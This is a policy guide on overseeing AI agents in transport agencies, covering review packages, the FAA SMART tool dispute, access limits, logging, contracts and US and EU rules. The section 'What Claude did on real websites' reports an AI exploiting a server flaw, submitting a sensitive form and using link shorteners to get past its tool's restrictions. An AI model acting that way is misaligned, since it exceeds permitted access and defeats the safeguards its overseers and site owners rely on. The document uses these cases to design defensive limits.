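Sensitivity tests show the reviewer where to spend time. Suppose the city will allow the closure if it adds less than 60 seconds per vehicle, and the main run gives 40. With 10 percent more traffic, the added delay is 52 seconds, so a moderate error in the count wouldn't change the decision. If only a third of drivers switch streets instead of half, the added delay is 75 seconds, which is over the limit. The reviewer should spend most of the available hour on the evidence for the switching. If there is none,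 the city should count traffic on both streets during a short trial closure. The assurer needs to choose some of the tests, because the agent may not vary an assumption it hasn't identified.

An agent's list of unchecked items is also unreliable, because it can leave out whatever the agent overlooked. The agency should therefore give the agent a fixed checklist, with a place to record how someone checked each item or that nobody did. An entry such as "Signal timings: taken from the 2019 plan, not confirmed on site" is much more useful than a general warning that results may contain errors.

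A package can also be too long. If a study involved 400 tool calls, the reviewer should first see the few dozen that changed a file or set a value, and be able to open the full log if needed. Holding back the agent's answer until the reviewer has looked at the inputs and written down a rough expectation also helps. Otherwise, a reviewer who would have expected about two minutes of delay may see the agent's answer of 10 seconds and find reasons to believe it instead of investigating.

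A good package can make a simulation much quicker to review, but judging whether the simulated drivers behave like real ones still takes time and local knowledge. The assurer must also be free to send the study back, and the agency should record how often this happens. If the assurer has approved all of the last 200 studies, the agency should plant some errors to find out whether the studies were good or the checking was poor.

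### What lawmakers asked about an air traffic tool

A dispute in the United States in autumn 2026 shows what elected officials may want to know when an agency answers safety questions by saying that humans are in control. On 21 September the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using a tool called SMART at three Washington-area airports. The company Air Space Intelligence developed it under an $875 million, 12-year contract. The tool combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and recommend schedule changes. Officials describe it as predictive software, so it may not be an agent of the kind discussed here, but it raises the same questions about review.

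*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes how specialists in Washington analyse the data and forward the system's recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia, which sends them to local facilities. Managers there decide whether to use them, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause the tool. Representative April McClain Delaney, who led the request, said, "Explain who is accountable when something goes wrong" (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy replied that the tool was essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers would always control the airspace (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool in Washington*).

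Duffy's reply is a version of the human-review argument, and many of the lawmakers' questions are about its assumptions. They asked what training staff had received, having heard that some safety workers learned of the launch only days before or not at all. They asked how much weight staff should give a recommendation, and whether controllers could override one after local managers had accepted it. They also asked whether the FAA records each acceptance and override, and where.

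The lawmakers also asked which official had approved the tool's use and on what basis, whether the FAA had skipped any safety steps to meet the launch date, and how the tool performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They asked who would judge the planned 90-day evaluation and by what measures, and they asked about federal requirements for high-impact AI.

*Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported on 2 October that a private conversation with the FAA's administrator had eased some of Representative Don Beyer's worries. But a week later Beyer joined other lawmakers in signing the letter that asked for a pause and for documents.

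The FAA extended SMART to all 22 of the country's regional control centres on 10 November, 50 days into the 90-day evaluation. By the agency's count, staff had used the tool to reroute 180 flights since September, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. The total saving of 30 flying hours is a real but modest benefit. These figures don't measure safety or show how often staff rejected a recommendation. If staff had accepted 180 of 185 recommendations, the lawmakers might have asked whether anyone was really reviewing them, whereas 180 of 900 would have raised the question of why so many were unsuitable.

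Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped flights across the country for nearly five hours. The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November. According to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026), they had still received no substantive proof that the FAA had validated the tool before the expansion. They asked for the validation data and the safeguards against an outage, and set a deadline of 30 November.

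The lawmakers also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. If the reports are true, they undermine the premise that staff have the authority to reject a recommendation, because staff who expect punishment for raising a concern are less likely to reject one.

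## Access limits, records, contracts and legal duties

A reviewer can send a study back only if the agent hasn't already acted on it. An agency therefore needs technical limits that hold even when the agent misunderstands its task and nobody is watching. The level of action the agency has approved determines which limits to set:

| Level | What the agent's account can do | What it can't reach | Who releases the result |
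|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Read copies of counts, manuals and ridership records | The originals | The employee who asked |
| Draft | Also write to a drafts folder | The agency's website, email and filing portals | A named approver |
| Analyse | Also run simulations on its own copy of the traffic model | The master model and the held-back validation data | The engineer in charge |
| Change a live system | Request a change from a pre-approved list | The signal controllers themselves | An operator, for each change |

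### How the limits work

Read-only access is reliable because the database enforces it. If the agent tries to correct a traffic count that looks wrong, the database blocks the change and logs the attempt. But an agent that can read fare-card records and open web pages could still paste a passenger's journeys into a search box. The agency should remove card numbers before giving the agent the data, and restrict where the agent can send anything.

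The agent also needs its own copy of the traffic model. Suppose it closes Mill Street in the office's shared network file and doesn't reopen it. A colleague who forecasts traffic on the bypass the next week will get too many vehicles, because the model has diverted Mill Street's drivers onto the bypass. With a separate copy, the mistake affects only the agent's study. If the agent has made an improvement, such as adding a missing turn lane, an engineer can copy that change into the shared file.

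The National Academies' *The Power and Promise of AI* (2026), a chapter of a report on new technology in transport, makes a similar distinction. It defines a decision-support tool as one that recommends actions but does not itself change anything in the digital or physical world. By that definition, an agent that edits the shared network file does more than support decisions, even though the edit doesn't change any physical street.

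The safest way to limit an agent's access to live traffic signals is to give it no connection to their controllers. The agent can receive detector readings through a one-way feed and save a proposed timing plan as a file for an engineer to check and load. Removing the signal-control tool from the agent's list of tools isn't enough if the agent has a command line on a computer that can still reach the controllers over the network.

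Approval before publication works best when a separate program holds the password needed to publish. The agent submits a document to this program, which shows it to the approver and records a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. After approval, the program publishes the file only if its fingerprint still matches. Otherwise the agent could try to correct a table after the approver had read it.

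An agent can still do a lot within the limits in the table. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role and Use Within State DOTs* (Egge, Tate and colleagues, 2026), a report for a group of southeastern state transport departments, describes a hypothetical agent that creates a work order for potholes spotted in dashcam footage, plans the repair route and adjusts the schedule for staff and weather. Under these limits, the agent could prepare the order, route and schedule, and a supervisor would issue the order.

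### What Claude did on real websites

Written instructions are a weak substitute for such limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It also worked around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web tool.

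According to Anthropic, the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact. The company notified each government agency involved. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*), even though it trains the model and can change its instructions at will.

These examples come from tests and internal use, so an agency can't use them to estimate how often a planning agent would do something similar. But an agent studying a road near the county line could need the neighbouring county's traffic counts, find them behind a login, and look for another way in when it should stop and ask.

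Link shorteners also make a list of forbidden sites a poor defence, because a short link hides the address it leads to. It's safer to send all the agent's web traffic through a gateway that permits only listed sites and checks the final address after any redirection. Many studies can run without web access. For example, the agent can simulate Mill Street offline once someone has downloaded the map.

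Transport agencies also run websites that other people's AI agents may visit. If a permit portal accepts any correctly filled form, an AI agent could submit an application that nobody meant to send, so it makes sense to require the applicant to confirm each application before staff act on it.

### Stopping and undoing

Closing the chat window may not stop an agent, because a simulation or a queued request can keep running. A stop control should cancel the agent's credentials, end its running jobs and block any request still waiting for approval. Staff should practise using it during the trial period, and someone on every shift needs the authority to use it without first asking a manager.

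File changes are easy to undo if the system saves a version before each one, but changes on the street are harder to undo because their effects on traffic can persist. Suppose a bad signal plan lets 6 vehicles a minute leave a side street where 10 a minute arrive. After 15 minutes, 60 vehicles are waiting. The operator then restores the old plan, which lets 14 a minute leave. Because 10 a minute are still arriving, the queue shrinks by 4 a minute and takes another 15 minutes to clear.

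For that reason, any live change should expire automatically. If the controller returns to the normal plan after five minutes unless an operator renews the change, the same mistake produces a queue of 20 vehicles. Some actions can't be undone, such as emailing a contractor or filing a document with a court, and an agent should never be able to take them without approval.

### What to record

The review package contains most of what an agency needs to explain a single study. The agency also has to record approvals and incidents, and keep everything long after the review ends.

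| Record | What to keep | A question it could answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings and instructions | Did the supplier change the model before this study? |
| Tools | Version of each program and manual | Did the agent use the HCM 7 or the HCM 7.1 method? |
| Inputs | The files themselves, with their dates and sources | Was the count from a school holiday? |
| Tool calls | Every command and result, including failures | Which lane did the agent close? |
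| Approvals | Who approved which file, when, and with what changes | Did the engineer see the final version? |
| Incidents | Blocked attempts, errors found late, and what staff did about them | Had this happened before? |

A web link is a poor record of an input because the page can change. This problem will grow if agents start choosing their own sources. According to the National Academies chapter, an agentic tool could update its own knowledge base and so change its recommendations, perhaps in real time. The chapter also describes a road-safety tool being developed by Caltrans, California's transport department. Its first version took in 12 datasets and 29,000 websites or documents. If such a tool recommended a crossing in March and a different design in June, the agency could explain the difference only if it had saved the passages the tool used each time.

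Printed manuals change through a formal process on a published schedule, so an engineer can show which edition was in force when they made a decision. If an AI tool's advice has changed since an engineer followed it, the engineer needs a saved copy to show what the advice was. The chapter notes that using printed manuals gives agencies and engineers legal liability protection.

An engineer can repeat the tool calls even if the supplier has retired the model. With the saved files, settings and SUMO version, the simulation will run five years later without any language model. Storing 40 studies a month at 2 gigabytes each takes 960 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

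### Public records and legal challenges

Public-records laws determine some of what an agency must keep and disclose. In August 2026 the US National Archives issued guidance on which AI-related materials federal agencies must preserve. According to Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, using AI does not automatically create a federal record, and no single approach suits every agency. States have their own laws, so a city should settle what it must keep and disclose with its records officer before the agent's first study.

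An agency could reasonably treat a planner's casual question about a bus route as a passing exchange, and everything used to produce a published study as part of that study. The agent's log may contain personal data, such as a resident's comment or a passenger's trips, so the agency needs a way to remove that data before releasing the log.

Opponents of a project can use the record too. When someone challenges a US federal agency's decision, the court normally reviews the information the agency had when it decided and asks whether the agency considered the relevant facts and explained its choice. In 2015 a federal court in Wisconsin ruled against a plan to widen State Highway 23 because officials had not adequately explained how they arrived at their traffic forecasts, which people had produced with conventional models.

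An agent could make that kind of explanation easier or much harder, depending on how well its work is logged. Suppose a shopkeeper sues over the closure of Mill Street and asks why the study assumed that half of the drivers would switch to the parallel street. With a good log, the city can show that an engineer chose the figure on 3 May based on a trial closure. Otherwise, it would have to rely on an explanation written after the lawsuit began, which a court would give much less weight than a record made at the time.

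Some suppliers may delete an agent's logs after a month. If the council votes on a closure three months after the study, those logs will be gone before anyone can challenge the decision. The agency should keep its own copy at least until the deadline for legal challenges has passed. It should keep the records of a twenty-year forecast for longer, so that people can later learn why the forecast was right or wrong.

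### Buying an agent

An agency's contract determines how much of this it can enforce. Egge and colleagues found that most state transport departments will buy AI from vendors instead of building it, which makes purchasing rules one of their main means of control. They catalogued more than 60 uses of AI in transport agencies. They also found that no state prohibits AI, but some require a central state authority to approve each system.

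Central approval can discourage small experiments, as the report points out. A state could avoid this by exempting agents that only read copies of public data and requiring full approval for any that can publish or change a record. The risk depends on what the agent's account can do, so the exemption would be easy to define and check.

Five contract terms matter most:

| Term | What the agency should ask for | What happens without it |
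|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | Warning before any change to the model, its settings or its tools, and the right to keep the old version while testing | The tested agent disappears overnight |
| Test access | Permission to run the agency's own tests, plant faults and share the results with other agencies | The agency has to rely on the vendor's demonstration |
| Data rights | Ownership of inputs and results, and no training on the agency's data without written consent | Detour plans or passenger records end up in a product sold to others |
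| Log export | Complete logs in a format that ordinary software can read, during the contract and after it ends | The agency can't answer a records request |
| Liability | A clear statement of who pays for which kinds of error, backed by insurance | The agency pays for all of them |

The vendor may be unable to give the agency enough notice, because it often rents its language model from another company. If an acceptance test takes six weeks to run and check, the agency needs more than six weeks' notice. A vendor that gets only 30 days' notice from its own supplier can't promise that, so the agency should ask to see what the supplier has promised.

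Liability is likely to be the hardest term to negotiate. Suppose an agent costs $60,000 a year and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If the city builds a turn lane on the wrong approach and correcting it costs $400,000, the city pays at least $340,000. A vendor can fairly object that it can't insure every road designed with its software, especially when an engineer has approved the design. A reasonable split would make the vendor responsible for faults it controls, such as an untested update or a corrupted log, and the agency responsible for engineering judgement.

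Small agencies have little power to demand any of this alone, but a vendor has a reason to build a log format if twenty cities ask for the same one. The U.S. Department of Transportation describes shared libraries of templates, contract language and lessons from earlier purchases, and listed a national webinar on buying AI for 17 September 2026.

### What transport agencies are discussing

Contracts were among the main subjects when 20 transport agencies and national partner organisations met in Sacramento in May 2026. Caltrans hosted the two-day exchange, which dealt more with AI for running existing roads than for planning new ones. The National Operations Center of Excellence's *AI for TSMO Peer Exchange Report* says that agencies had clearly moved on from asking whether and why to use AI to asking how to set up, pay for, contract for, govern and staff it.

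The meeting followed a half-day online exchange in June 2025, attended by 43 practitioners from 28 agencies, according to NOCoE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support TSMO Organizations* (2025). At that point, participants were still discussing current uses and opportunities. People who attend such meetings are probably keener on AI than their colleagues, so the change may be less advanced elsewhere.

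Caltrans, the host, already had some experience with generative AI. It put one platform into production in August 2025 and a second that November, 18 months after the second platform's proof of concept. NASCIO (2026), the association of state chief information officers, reports that Caltrans defined success criteria and risk reviews before production and set up a governance subcommittee during the work. Caltrans started both platforms within existing budgets and later asked for more money to expand. Setting the criteria first is good practice because a team that has spent 18 months on a tool will find it hard to set a standard that the tool fails.

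For a July 2025 report for Wisconsin's transport department, *Artificial Intelligence in Transportation*, Chen, Li and colleagues sent a survey to more than 100 professionals and interviewed experts from state departments and engineering firms. State agencies cared most about trustworthiness and practical use, while academics cared more about innovation. The main barriers to using AI were fragmented data, too little training, and a lack of ways for agencies to work together. The report recommends better data governance, training at several levels, clear AI policies and a range of outside partners. It suggests starting with projects in asset management, safety and traffic operations.

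The report's roadmap leaves generative AI applications until at least year eight, which would be 2033. That part is out of date, because Caltrans had two such platforms running within four months of the report's publication. The advice to sort out the data first still holds, because an agent can't recover a missing count or tell which of two conflicting files is current.

Traffic operations also need more care than their place among the first projects might suggest, because they range from detecting crashes on camera to choosing live signal plans. The National Academies chapter rates chatbots for customer surveys as fairly low-risk but warns that risks grow as agents take on more critical tasks. State and local agencies can also consult a playbook on agentic AI that the Urban Institute, a research organisation, published in September 2026. Levinson (2026), in *Urban Institute releases guidance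 for state and local agentic AI adoption*, says it helps agencies prepare for such systems and maintain them responsibly.

### US federal rules on high-impact AI

The main federal rules are in memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, dates it to 3 April 2025. The memorandum binds federal agencies such as FHWA and the FAA, but not state transport departments or cities, which could still adopt its test.

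The memorandum's strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI. According to the definition quoted in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a summary from the law firm Wiley, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of several listed matters, including health and safety, critical infrastructure, public safety, and access to government services. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards* includes safety functions for critical infrastructure among its examples.

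For high-impact uses, agencies have to test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it and keep trained people in charge. The memorandum gave them a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* notes that it also allows waivers when an agency can justify them.

An agent that only advises can therefore be high-impact, because the definition depends on how far a decision rests on the AI's output. Suppose a federal engineer has to decide whether a work-zone plan is safe. If the engineer has inspected the site and done a separate calculation, the agent's estimate is one piece of evidence among several. But the agent's report is a principal basis for the decision if the engineer has 45 minutes and nothing else to go on, even though the engineer makes the final decision.

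A practical test is whether the official could still justify the decision without the agent's output. If so, the use is probably outside the category. Looking something up in a manual or counting bus transfers is normally outside it too, because neither significantly affects the listed matters by itself.

The Office of Personnel Management took a more lenient view of AI in federal hiring in August 2026. It told agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants likely falls outside the category that needs more risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency might argue that the same applies to an agent supporting a traffic engineer. The comparison is weak where the engineer cannot estimate the result independently, and also because a wrong signal plan can injure people before anyone can appeal.

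Two agencies could reach different conclusions about the same product. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, points out that agencies now have to do more to build their own governance, and that those with fewer resources may struggle to provide the same safeguards. An agency that decides its agent isn't high-impact should write down why, and review the decision whenever staff start to rely on the agent more.

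A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers federal purchases of AI. It exempts common commercial products that have substantial non-AI uses and include AI only as an added feature. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) gives the example of an ordinary word processor that suggests text or corrects spelling, whereas word-processing software used mainly for its AI would likely be covered. By the same reasoning, a drawing program that suggests layer names would probably be exempt, and a planning agent sold as an agent would probably be covered. Scheduling software with a built-in agent could be covered or exempt, depending on whether the agency bought it for the agent.

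### The EU AI Act and road traffic

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, bases its list of high-risk uses on a system's intended purpose. The list includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Its preamble describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people's health and safety, but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function.

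A planning agent that only advises is generally outside this definition. A bypass forecast plays no part in operating today's traffic, and a study of Mill Street informs a city decision but doesn't itself protect anyone on the street. An error in either could contribute to a crash only after engineers had designed, checked and built something.

Agents used in a traffic control room may or may not be safety components under the Act. If an agent recommends signal timings to reduce delay, and a separate device prevents conflicting green lights, the agent probably isn't a safety component because the device performs the safety function. If an agent advises operators whether to close a lane after a crash, a wrong answer could leave an injured driver exposed to traffic within seconds. That agent looks much more like a safety component, even though a person gives the order. The Act also exempts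 some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those doing a narrow preparatory task, but the provider has to document its reasons.

The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, automatic logging and human oversight. An organisation using one must keep its logs for at least six months. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list. An agency should confirm the date in the current consolidated text before planning around it.

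A disclosure duty can affect an advisory agent sooner. From 2 August 2026, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility. A city whose agent drafts a road closure notice can meet the exception by having a named employee check and approve it, which the limits on drafting already require.

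The table applies both sets of rules to five uses. The American column assumes that the user is a federal agency.

| What the agent does | High-impact under M-25-21? | High-risk under the EU Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a rule in a manual | Normally no | No |
| Forecasts traffic on a bypass | Yes, if a decision with a significant effect on a listed matter rests mainly on it | Generally no |
| Drafts a work-zone plan | Probably, if officials adopt it with little independent checking | Unclear, because the plan protects people but the agent doesn't operate the traffic |
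| Advises operators on lane closures after crashes | Probably | Probably |
| Changes live signals | Yes, where safety depends on its output | Yes, if its failure could endanger people |

A city can also make an agent high-risk under the EU AI Act by changing its intended purpose. The city then takes on the duties of a provider, which are much heavier than those of a user. Suppose a European city buys an agent for planning studies, and a technician later connects it to the signal network to handle crashes at night. Once the high-risk rules apply, the city would have to meet the requirements for a safety system, even though the vendor never designed or tested the agent as one.
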